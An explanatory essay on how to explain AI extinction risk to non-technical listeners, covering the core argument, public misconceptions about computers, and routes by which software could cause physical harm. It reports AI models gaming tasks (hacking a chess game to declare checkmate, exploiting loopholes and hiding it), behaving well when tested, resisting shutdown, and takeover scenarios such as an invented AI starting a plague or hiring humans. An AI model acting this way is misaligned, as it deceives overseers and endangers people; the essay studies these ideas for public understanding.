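# Explaining AI Risk to People Without a Technical Background

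## What the argument asks a listener to accept

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Books for general readers have made the case since at least 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The argument is hard to explain to someone without a technical background because it depends on facts about computers and brains that most people have never needed to know.

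Two events brought the argument to a wide public. One was the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers wanted to make the worst risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. But the statement gives no reasons, so readers learn that eminent people are worried without learning why an AI would kill anybody.

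In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave their reasons in a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for two decades. They explain mostly by analogy and spend three chapters on a story about an invented AI, Sable, that takes over the world. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) called the book vivid but "not a knockdown argument".

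### The five claims

Stripped of its stories, the argument is a chain:

1. AI may come to outperform people at most mental tasks.
2. Developers train AI in ways that do not fix its goals.
3. The goals it ends up with may differ from ours.
4. It could act on the world.
5. People could fail to stop it.

Writers divide the argument into steps differently. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true. A listener who gives each of the five claims here 80 percent, on the same assumption, ends up at about 33 percent. A single claim that she finds very unlikely makes the conclusion very unlikely too, however well the speaker has argued the rest. If she gives four of the claims 80 percent and the other 2 percent,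 she ends up below 1 percent.

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms humans at almost every mental task. To think one is possible, a listener has to accept that a machine can do whatever brains do, and that human ability is not the upper limit. MIRI's *The Problem* supports this by comparing chips with brains. Transistors, the tiny switches in a chip, can change state at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The birth canal limited how large a human brain could evolve, because a wider one would have interfered with walking upright, but a company that wants ten times the computing power can sometimes just connect ten times as many chips. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and played it better than any human after three days.

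Switching speed is not the same as intelligence, and Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Still, this claim takes less imagination than it once did. *Loss of control*, a long introduction from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites OpenAI's announcement that one of its internal models had made significant progress on an 80-year-old mathematical problem, using an approach that humans had not explored.

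The claim about training conflicts with the common picture of software as a program that does what somebody typed. Kraus explains that engineers arrange billions of numbers in repetitive mathematical structures, and a fairly simple procedure then adjusts those numbers over months as it works through trillions of words. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the system behaves, but nobody can work out that behaviour by reading 500 billion of them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour. No line in the file specifies the goal, so engineers can't correct the goal by editing a line. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the argument in order to test it, includes the admission that nobody knows of a procedure for giving a powerful AI a specific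 goal.

In this argument, an AI has a goal if it keeps steering towards some result and works around whatever gets in the way. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program. When an opponent blocks its plan, it switches to another way of trying to win. The word "goal" can mislead newcomers because it suggests feelings, which the argument doesn't require.

The argument asks a listener to accept that an AI may pursue a different result from the one its makers trained it to reach, which the field calls misalignment. 80,000 Hours gives two small examples. When researchers asked some AI models to win at chess, the models hacked the game so that it declared checkmate. Another AI learned a simple racing game in which a shiny coin always lay along the route. When the researchers moved the coin off the shortest path, the AI veered after it and sometimes lost the race.

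The favourite analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and this gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until people invented junk food. The analogy only helps listeners who already understand that evolution shapes behaviour without intending anything. Others need that explained as well. Kraus also doubts that the analogy fits, because no engineer could pause evolution, run tests and make changes.

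The five claims do not explain why an AI that likes coins would threaten humanity. The missing step is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals. You need fuel whichever city you are driving to. In the same way, an AI with almost any long-term goal will do better if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and gains resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical examination of the argument, identifies two premises that rest on this idea: some AI systems will seek power over people, and safe goals are hard to find. The evidence so far is mixed. 80,000 Hours, which thinks the case for extreme risk is strong but not decisive, reports that current systems knowingly exploit loopholes and sometimes try to hide it. It has not seen substantial evidence that they seek power unprompted or keep one open-ended goal from task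 to task.

To believe that such a system could act on the world, a listener has to accept that software can reach money, machines and people through a network. She also has to accept that a trained AI is a file and, unlike a person, can be copied. 80,000 Hours imagines hundreds of millions of AI workers, all copied from one original and sharing whatever hidden goal it had.

The remaining step is that people could not count on switching a dangerous system off. MIRI argues that being switched off gets in the way of nearly any goal, so a capable system would try to prevent it even without a survival instinct. 80,000 Hours adds that AI systems often seem to recognise when someone is testing them, which would let a dangerous one behave well until it mattered, and that companies and governments in a race have reasons to skip precautions. Kraus finds the book least convincing on this point. In the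 book's scenario, the company behind Sable does no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague. Kraus thinks that visible trouble along the way would put people on their guard, and that cheap AI monitors could read a suspect system's messages and memory. A listener could reasonably accept the earlier steps and reject this one.

### Four different results

A speaker who asks whether the argument "worked" could mean at least four things. Comprehension means the listener can say what each step claims and why the next is supposed to follow. Plausibility means she thinks the outcome described could really happen. Concern means she worries about it, and support for action means she would back some measure, such as a law or a pause in development.

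A listener can understand the argument, believe it, be frightened by it or support action on it without doing any of the other three. Suppose Denise, a bus driver, goes to a talk on AI at her local library. She might be able to retell every step, including the part about junk food, and still think it nonsense because she can't believe that a machine will ever outthink a person. Or she might stop following at "weights" and still find it quite likely that AI will wipe us out, as she has thought about most inventions since the bomb, yet sleep well and sign nothing. The plague in the speaker's story could keep her awake for a week even though she can't reconstruct the argument, calls it far-fetched and wants no new laws. Or she could sign a petition for a pause without understanding the argument, believing it or being frightened by it, because her nephew lost his illustration work to an image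 generator and she would sign anything that slowed those companies down.

Researchers whom Carlsmith asked to review his report put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at anywhere from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10. A gap as wide as the reviewers' is unlikely to be the result of some of them failing to follow the text. Surveys of the public can lead to the opposite mistake of taking agreement for understanding. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. That figure measures how many people find the threat plausible, and perhaps how concerned they are, but not how many could explain it or what they would want done.

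### Why explanations go wrong

The most direct aim of an explanation is to be understood, and explanations often fail even at that. The argument relies on knowledge that Denise doesn't have, and three older ideas help explain why both speakers and listeners misjudge the size of this comprehension gap.

*Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007) discusses the number of explanatory steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion. Its example is a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation", which is a weighty reason to a physicist but mildly interesting at best to someone who never learned why scientists value simplicity. Yudkowsky thought that explainers tend to go back one step when they need to go back two or more, and that a listener who hears a claim with no visible support concludes that the speaker is crazy.

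This can happen at many points in the AI argument. Suppose the speaker tells Denise that an AI would resist being switched off because it couldn't reach its goal otherwise. The speaker has gone back one step, but Denise also needs to know that a program can have a goal without having feelings, that nobody typed the goal in and so nobody can simply delete it, and that the program might notice someone trying to switch it off and have some way to respond. Very short versions skip even more steps. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* suggests two jargon-free sentences, which say that many experts expect AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans soon, and that there is a good chance we won't be able to control them. These are easy to follow, but they leave out all the steps between the first claim and the last.

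Yudkowsky himself gives little evidence for the idea. He reasons that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people who shared nearly all their background knowledge, so someone who found a new oasis only had to say where it was and never had to explain water. This is a conjecture about prehistory, and he ran no experiment. The advice to start from what the audience already accepts could be sound even if the conjecture is wrong.

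The second idea has better evidence behind it. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether people who know something can set it aside when they predict the judgement of people who don't. First, 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and predicted each one's earnings for 1980. Other students then saw the same reports with the true earnings filled in, and had to guess what the first group had predicted. The researchers modelled their guesses like this:

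$$\text{guess} = w \times \text{true earnings} + (1 - w) \times \text{first group's prediction}$$

The value of *w* is zero if people can ignore what they know and one if they assume that everyone knows it. For example, if the first group predicted earnings of $3.40 and the true figure was $3.60, a guess of $3.50 gives a *w* of one half. The actual guesses leaned towards the truth, although the researchers paid a dollar for each guess within 10 percent of the first group's prediction. Guesses by students who had not seen the true earnings did not lean that way. One company's report mentioned a temporary 30-cent reduction in the previous year's earnings, and the true figure for 1980 was about 30 cents higher. To someone who knows the 1980 figure, that clue looks like something any reader would have spotted.

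Telling students the right answer after each guess made no difference to the bias, though only 13 people were in that condition. A market in which informed students traded against one another cut the bias by about half, but a speaker in a library has no such market to correct her.

A 1990 study by Elizabeth Newton, a Stanford graduate student, is closer to explaining AI than guessing an earnings forecast is. She had people tap out the rhythm of well-known songs for listeners to identify. The listeners could hear the taps but not the melody the tappers had in their heads, and according to the University of Arizona, they got 3 out of 120.

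The third idea is that listeners overestimate how well they understand how things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. People rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell by roughly half a standard deviation, according to later researchers, which is a moderate effect. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking pasta.

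It is less clear what people discover when their ratings fall. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Confidence also dropped for the five devices they had not explained. In further experiments, which added a comparison group that explained nothing, trying to explain a zipper made people less sure that they understood how snow forms. Trying to explain something therefore seems to make people humbler about their understanding in general, and it may not help a listener identify which step she missed.

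Part of the illusion may come from confusing knowledge of how to use something with knowledge of its mechanism. The question *How does this work?* can mean either, and *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who can explain how to use something may feel they have explained its mechanism. These experiments used zippers and weather, not chatbots, so extending them to AI is a guess. It's a natural one, though, because someone who uses a chatbot every day knows very well how to work it.

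Learners seem especially prone to overrate their understanding when someone explains something to them, for instance in an online video, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. So if Denise nods through a smooth talk, the speaker learns very little about whether she understands it. The speaker would learn much more by asking her to explain, in her own words, why a machine without feelings would resist being switched off.

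## What listeners believe about computers

Listeners already have ideas about computers from using them, from work and from films. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls such ideas folk theories, informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to treat it. (Large language models are the trained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) Experts hold folk theories too, and most of these theories start from something true.

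People also tend to think they know more about AI than they do. In a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, 59 percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48 percent, about what random guessing would produce. Among daily users, 82 percent said they understood the basics, but their average score was only 49 percent.

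Five common beliefs do particular damage to an explanation, because each one blocks a different step of the argument.

### A computer does only what its programmers told it to do

A listener who believes that computers only follow instructions people wrote can't accept that developers train AI in ways that don't guarantee which goals it will have. If an AI does something terrible, she will assume that somebody wrote an instruction to do it and that somebody else can delete the instruction.

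*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41.5 percent of 2,519 US adults surveyed in October 2025 at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". They agreed even though the survey had told them that AI lets machines "learn" and that some of it works without human supervision. Because the wording is loose, some who agreed may only have meant that a chatbot waits for a request. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports an August 2025 poll that asked 2,301 US adults more directly how AI learns to write. A third thought programmers wrote down rules for it, 23 percent thought people typed in answers to millions of questions, and 39 percent correctly chose reading huge amounts of text.

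Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, gave 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians and their staff. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that the parliamentarians were very surprised that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown. This is a campaigner's anecdote, and nobody tested what the parliamentarians knew beforehand, so it can't show how many people in Parliament believe that engineers program this behaviour.

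What these listeners are missing is that engineers write a program that does the training, and the training produces the numbers that determine how the AI behaves. A tiny example shows how. Suppose Denise, the bus driver at the library talk, wants a program that predicts how many minutes late her bus will be. A programmer gives it this formula:

$$\text{guess} = a \times \text{red lights} + b \times \text{roadworks}$$

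The programmer does not know the right values of *a* and *b*, and simply sets both to 1. The program then finds better values like this:

1. On Monday, Denise meets 4 red lights and 1 set of roadworks. The program guesses 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5 minutes.
2. She was really 8 minutes late, so the guess was 3 too low.
3. The program raises each number by 0.05 × the error × the count that goes with it. So *a* rises by 0.05 × 3 × 4 = 0.6, to 1.6, and *b* rises by 0.05 × 3 × 1 = 0.15, to 1.15. The guess for Monday would now be 7.55.
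4. On Tuesday, she meets 2 red lights and 2 sets of roadworks and is 10 minutes late. The program guesses 5.5, which is 4.5 too low, and the same rule moves *a* to 2.05 and *b* to 1.6.

At this point *a* is too high, but later corrections bring it down. After going through both days fifty times, the program has set *a* to about 1.01 and *b* to about 3.99, without anyone typing in those numbers. These values mean that a red light delays Denise by about a minute and roadworks delay her by about four.

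A language model goes through the same loop with billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. It takes in some text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose the next word in the text is "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 2 percent. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 3.9. At 50 percent, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to more text.

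After a model's initial training, developers train it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. Lin points out that this second stage changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Many people instead imagine it as a safety filter on top of a neutral machine.

Campaigners shorten all this to the slogan "AI is grown, not built". *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) recommends it because parliamentarians can remember and repeat it. The slogan conveys that nobody wrote the behaviour line by line, but it also makes AI sound alive and hides how much people decide. They choose which text the AI learns from and which answers earn a good rating, and even in Denise's program somebody had to choose the formula.

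Programmers can grasp part of the problem more easily because they already know that a computer can follow its instructions exactly and still do something nobody wanted. The chips that run a language model do exactly the multiplications that the code specifies. But years of fixing ordinary software also teach programmers to expect that unwanted behaviour comes from a faulty line of code that somebody can find and change, and a trained network may have no such line.

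### The people who made it know how it works

Listeners who believe that an AI's makers can see its goals are unlikely to accept that those goals may differ from ours. They assume the makers would notice a bad goal and correct it before selling the system.

Denise's program shows why the makers might not see it. The program has only two numbers, both labelled, so anyone can read *b* = 4 and say that roadworks add four minutes. But if it rained on every trip with roadworks, the 4 might measure the effect of roadworks, of rain or of both, and it would look the same in the file. Nobody would find out until Denise met roadworks on a dry day and the guess was wrong. The racing AI that veered after a coin had the same problem, since the coin had always lain along the route. A large language model is even harder to check, because it has hundreds of billions of numbers and none of them has a label.

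Programmers can read ordinary code line by line, helped by names such as "minutes_late" and often by notes from whoever wrote it. They can also pause the program to see which line did what. Large programs are too long for any one person to know thoroughly, so programmers already accept that people can build things they don't fully understand. But their experience misleads them if they expect that enough patient reading would explain a trained network, because its weights contain no names or notes.

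The makers of AI systems know the training procedure exactly and can test how a model behaves. But García Martínez quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying on a podcast that "maybe we now like understand 3%" of how AI systems work. The remark was offhand, and there is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but it is surprising from someone who sells these systems.

García Martínez quotes an advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who in February 2025 met a member of Congress unaware that people can't readily interpret large language models. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes congressional staff who come to him having been told only that their boss "wants to do something on AI." The article notes that Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. AI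 companies now provide much of the technical briefing.

### Somebody can always switch it off

A listener who is sure that people can always turn a computer off will reject the claim that they could fail to stop a dangerous AI. She is mostly right about today's chatbots, since the company that runs one can take it offline.

Denise may be picturing the plug behind her own computer, and may not realise that a trained AI is a file that can still run on other machines after one is switched off. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive small enough for a coat pocket. Running a model that size takes many specialised chips, which limits where a copy could work. Even so, somebody would have to know that something was wrong, find the right machines and have the authority to shut them down. The American advocate met the director of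 a congressional district office who wanted something to help explain what a data centre is, and anyone who doesn't know that will have trouble imagining where the switch would be.

Some listeners also trust people to shut down a dangerous AI. One British parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly, and reports that most people quickly see that they don't. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks a shutdown is guaranteed, but it doesn't show that a board would probably fail. Other parliamentarians had concluded the opposite from social media, asking how anyone would manage something as powerful as AI if nobody could get videos of suicides off the internet.

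Programmers know about backups, servers that restart a crashed program automatically, and how hard it is to turn off a system once other systems depend on it. But a programmer has stopped thousands of programs, none of which planned ahead to prevent it, while the argument about AI risk concerns a system that might plan ahead in this way.

### Harm would require consciousness or malice

Some people assume that an AI must be conscious or evil in order to scheme. García Martínez lists this among the misconceptions that can quietly derail a briefing. It keeps listeners from understanding instrumental convergence, the step in the argument that explains how an AI with an odd goal comes to threaten people. Listeners who hold this belief will think the speaker is predicting that computers will become conscious and angry.

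A system can do harm without malice if it pursues a result and ignores its other effects. A satnav, for example, can send lorries through a village because it doesn't take the residents into account. The AI in the argument would be far more capable and could plan around people who tried to stop it, but it wouldn't need to hate them to harm them. The argument leaves open whether an AI could be conscious.

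Films may contribute to the belief. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that a notable share of people's open-ended answers about AI mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The second film could be useful to a speaker because its plot is quite close to the argument about switching a system off. HAL, the film's computer, turns on the astronauts once it learns that they plan to disconnect it, and tells one of them that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it.

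*Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) draws on 25 two-hour interviews with members of the American public. It comes from the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people reason about public issues. The interviewees thought of technology as objective and well meant, and compared computers to spoons and hammers. When an AI did damage, they blamed "bad actors" who had misused it, or "glitches and inaccuracies".

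Neither bad actors nor glitches explain a system that behaves as its training shaped it to and still does something nobody wanted. If Denise thinks the danger comes from bad actors, she could be very worried about AI and want harsh penalties for criminals who use it, but see no reason to restrict the training of more powerful systems. If she thinks it comes from glitches, she will expect the company to send out a fix.

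The FrameWorks interviews, however, took place before ChatGPT came out and dealt with programs that make predictions for police, child welfare services and hospitals. The researchers wanted people to see how such programs reproduce unfairness and were not studying extinction. They give no percentages. People who think of all technology as a hammer would plausibly think of a superintelligence the same way, but these interviews can't establish that.

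Programmers may find it easier to accept that software can do harm without ill will, because they have seen a script delete the wrong folder. But the word "bug" can mislead them, because a bug is a departure from what the program should do, while the AI in this argument may be very good at what it does.

Descriptions of AI can also affect this belief. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people credit language models with different mental capacities when the models are presented to them as companions.

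### AI is no more than the chatbot I have tried

A parliamentary staffer once told García Martínez that ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" To someone who sees AI this way, the claim that it may come to outperform people at most mental tasks sounds silly, and the claim that it could act on the world sounds nearly as silly. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians in the first 70 or so briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used it occasionally for simple tasks, such as help with a speech.

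Many people haven't tried a chatbot. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, 49 percent used them, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* reports that chatbot users mainly search for information. That may explain why, in the August 2025 poll, 45 percent thought that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and only 28 percent knew that it guesses which words should come next. Regular users did no better, with 27 percent right, according to *How do people think AI works?*. Someone who pictures a database will find it hard to believe that AI could discover anything, let alone get around a person trying to stop it.

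Listeners are missing the fact that a chat window is only one way to use a model. Lin describes another, in which software treats the model's output as a command, carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. Developers call such systems agents. Suppose Denise asks an agent to get her the cheapest train to Leeds. The model produces a line of text, which the software treats as a search command. The software runs the search and adds the timetable to the model's next input. The model then produces another line, which the software uses to book the seat. The model only predicts the next tokens at each step, but the software turns those predictions into actions. Legislators may not encounter agents at work. According to Keeping Pace, a newsletter for congressional offices, no parliamentary institution had formally approved them for internal use in spring 2026, although lobbyists were already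 using them.

The 28 percent who gave the right answer in the poll can also go wrong. "It only predicts the next word" accurately describes how the model produces text, but many people take it as proof that the system can't do much. Programmers are especially prone to this mistake because they know that a model is a lot of multiplication, though the same is true of a weather forecast. They do, however, already know that one program can operate another.

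A listener may reasonably trust her own experience over a stranger's forecast, since she has seen chatbots make mistakes. But she has probably seen only one product, used for small jobs, perhaps a year or two ago, and that tells her little about the best systems or how fast they are improving. García Martínez often jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people more of a gut feeling for what is coming than any polished pitch. That is probably true, though watching a backflip teaches people nothing about how AI systems work.

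### What people compare AI to

Polls with fixed answers can only find beliefs their designers thought of. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, instead asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …" in their own words. They recruited 12,933 Americans, about a thousand a month in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They discarded 276 answers that ChatGPT seemed to have written and ended up with 11,790. Software sorted most of these into 50 groups by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 by hand.

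| Share of answers | Comparisons | One of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% each | tool; brain | "AI works like the engine on a car" |
| 7–9% each | search engine; assistant; robot; computer | "AI is like having a personal assistant" |
| 5% each | library; force that will shape the future | "an electronic encyclopedia of all the existing information" |
| 3–4% each | genie; mirror; child; teacher; synthesizer (something that combines materials, like a painter) | "AI is like a professor because it always has the answer" |
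| 2% each | friend; lifeform; animal; unexplored realm | "AI is like a tame wolf" |
| 1% or less | god; figure from folklore; thief | "AI is like a God because It knows everything" |

Tools, search engines and libraries together made up about a quarter of the answers. All three do nothing until somebody uses them, and a library contains only what other people have written, so these comparisons make it hard to imagine an AI with goals or new ideas. The people who compared AI to a child or to a dog learning tricks were closer to how training works. But most children and dogs turn out fine, so this comparison can suggest that AI will too.

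Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like the comparisons were by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". By that measure, the share of human-like comparisons grew by 34 percent over the period. The answers also became 41 percent warmer, meaning closer to words such as "friendly", and 8 percent less suggestive of competence. Comparisons to teachers, friends, assistants, children, robots and gods became more common, while comparisons to computers, search engines and synthesizers became rarer. A speaker who has prepared for "it's just a machine" may increasingly meet listeners who think of AI as a helpful acquaintance and who may find it just as hard to imagine AI working against them.

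The survey can't show why this happened, and it covers only Americans and ends in August 2024. People who compare AI to a human also don't necessarily think it has a mind. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, found that people lacked words for how chatbots work, so they used "thinking" and "reading". In the survey, age, gender, race and how often people used AI accounted for 12 percent of the variation in how much they trusted it, and knowing which of the 20 comparisons they had chosen added only 3 percentage points.

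The FrameWorks interviews help explain some of these comparisons. Besides glitches and bad actors, Conklin and colleagues describe three obstacles to understanding. People used "AI" to mean any impressive new gadget, such as a Fitbit, and overlooked the Google searches they did every day. They talked about data that someone "fed" into a machine and answers that it "spits out", but not about what happens in between, which is where Denise's *a* and *b* would be. And they kept asking whether AI would replace people. Those who thought of intelligence as stored information believed that computers would inevitably surpass people. Those who thought of it as feeling and creativity believed that computers never could. One of them said that robots caring for children or the sick was as unrealistic as "a dress made of water". If a speaker says that AI may outperform people at most mental tasks, the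 first group will find the claim obvious and the second will find it absurd.

FrameWorks recommends telling people that humans are always centrally involved in AI, from design to use. That makes sense for showing how human prejudice gets into a police computer. In a talk about existential risk, the same message could strengthen the belief that AI does only what people tell it to do.

FrameWorks also advises against opening with the mistaken belief, because people tend to remember what they hear first. García Martínez, however, sometimes clears up a misconception before getting to the main point. FrameWorks described its recommendations as initial and said that more specific advice would require further research. In the meantime, a speaker could start with the late bus and never mention the mistake.

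## How a computer program could cause physical harm

Someone might accept that a machine could outthink them and still ask how it could hurt anybody without hands. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains five stories in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone. Critch and Tsimerman wrote them mainly because people in policy debates kept asking "But how?"

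A computer program can cause physical harm only if it has some way to act on the world. *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay on AI risk by Nintil, points out that a superhuman AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle couldn't do anything of interest. The usual reply is that a program doesn't need a body, because it can also act through other software, communication networks, organisations and people, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They add that AI has used particular tools in experiments, but that this doesn't prove it could reliably run a power grid.

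### Five ways to act without a body

Computers control pumps, factories and power stations, and a mistake in a program can let a stranger take control of this equipment. People who think that breaking into computers just means stealing passwords may not know that it can cause physical harm. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010. Operators usually keep such equipment off the internet, but Stuxnet could spread on USB drives. People wrote Stuxnet, but AI agents can also break into computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

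Knowing more about computers also makes some stories harder to believe. In one popular story, the AI escapes by copying itself onto machines around the world. Nintil objected that home computers couldn't run a large model, so the copies would be useful only in big data centres, which tend to have good security. Reviewers of Nintil's essay replied that developers can shrink models, and that in one simulation, training a large model over the internet was only 1.3 to 3.5 times slower. Nintil conceded that shrinking models might make the story more plausible.

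Money would let an AI get things done that it couldn't do itself. Listeners may need to be told that a program can do paid work online and move money without appearing in person. It could also steal money. In 2021, a Brazilian meat company paid criminals $11 million in bitcoin, a digital currency, to undo a cyberattack that had stopped its entire American operation. According to Nintil, a capable AI could raise money in the same way.

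An AI with money could hire people to do physical tasks. Denise would find this easier to believe if she knew that AI can already produce realistic voices and video, and that many people work for employers they have never met. The people it hired wouldn't need to know they were working for a machine. Some presenters go much further and claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Nintil doubts this, using the example of Hitler, who was a gifted speaker but also exploited an anger that many Germans already felt. No speaker could have convinced them that paperclips were the only thing worth making. An AI could cause physical harm with much less persuasion, for example by hiring a driver or bribing a guard.

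Robots and armed drones need the least explaining because anyone can picture them, but a listener may not see why an AI would need so many. People run the power stations, mines and chip factories that keep it going, so an AI that killed everyone too early would soon lose its electricity. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of an AI takeover, the AIs therefore don't kill the last people until they have built a fleet of robots that can run an economy.

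The remaining route is engineered disease. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that it worries people more than conventional weapons do because a germ copies itself and can spread around the world. People know this from Covid, but fewer know that scientists can design viruses, or that some now use AI to do it, as Pappas reported in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* (August 2026).

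### Exotic technology, familiar means or no answer

Speakers explaining how an AI would win can choose a spectacular story. Yudkowsky's usual example, which Nintil quotes, involves nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules. The AI orders proteins over the internet and bribes or persuades somebody to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds artificial bacteria that spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and strike all at once. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower bound". He means that physics seems to allow at least this much, and that a superintelligence might find something better.

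The Nintil essay takes AI risk seriously but argues that stories like this make readers dismiss the whole case. It quotes a 2013 comment on the forum LessWrong that called nanotechnology an unnecessary "burdensome detail" and said it sounded absurd. It also quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who said in 2019 that many AI researchers tended to "bounce off" short versions of the argument. Neither quotation shows how many readers are put off by the nanotechnology, and the researchers Garfinkel described may have had other reasons. The objection is still plausible, because someone who has just learned that nobody types a goal into a trained AI may not be ready to accept a story about bacteria made of a diamond-like material.

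There are good replies to this objection. Nintil itself grants that many ordinary inventions used to be science fiction, and uses the term for future inventions that may or may not work out. Leaving out exotic technology can also hide a real disagreement. Researchers disagree about how easily anyone could improve on bacteria, according to a survey of AI safety research in the magazine Asterisk. If an AI could invent bacteria that outcompete natural ones, taking over the world would be fairly easy. Otherwise, a takeover would have to rely on more ordinary means and would probably look less like science fiction. A speaker who mentions only ordinary means has assumed, without saying so, that an AI couldn't invent such bacteria. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that some stories contain more detail than the evidence supports, but note that accident researchers have long studied, without reference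 to AI, how small failures spread through connected systems.

The slogan "Stuxnet, not Skynet" sums up the plainer answer. Skynet is the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Nintil tries to make the case this way, using an imaginary AI with limited abilities. It has no nanotechnology, makes no revolutionary discoveries, can't improve itself much, and is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. But it is fast, has an excellent memory and plans well. Nintil compares it to a version of Google whose employees communicate by telepathy, remember whatever they like and think 100 times faster than other people. Nintil judges that such a company could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time.

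That picture seems much easier for Denise to accept, since she already knows that large organisations can do things no single person can. It can help answer "But how?", but Nintil assumes that the AI has the goal of making Earth unfit for life, so the picture gives her no reason to think an AI would have that goal.

A speaker can also decline to say how a program would cause harm. If Denise played chess against a grandmaster, she could be nearly certain of losing without knowing which moves would beat her. If she could predict all the moves, she would be as good as the grandmaster. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the writer Vernor Vinge. On this view, people can't say exactly how a superintelligence would defeat them, for the same reason that Denise can't name the move that will checkmate her.

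Nintil replies that the world differs from a game. People today know roughly how the physical world works, whereas somebody in the tenth century couldn't have imagined an air conditioner because nobody then understood the physics. People can also predict an AI's broad steps, such as gaining resources and protecting itself, even if the details would surprise them. Nintil does expect surprises in software, where an attacker can test ideas exactly. In 2021, for example, attackers took over phones through a flaw in how the phones read an old image format. Nintil doesn't expect such surprises in politics, and is very sceptical that an AI could start a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy.

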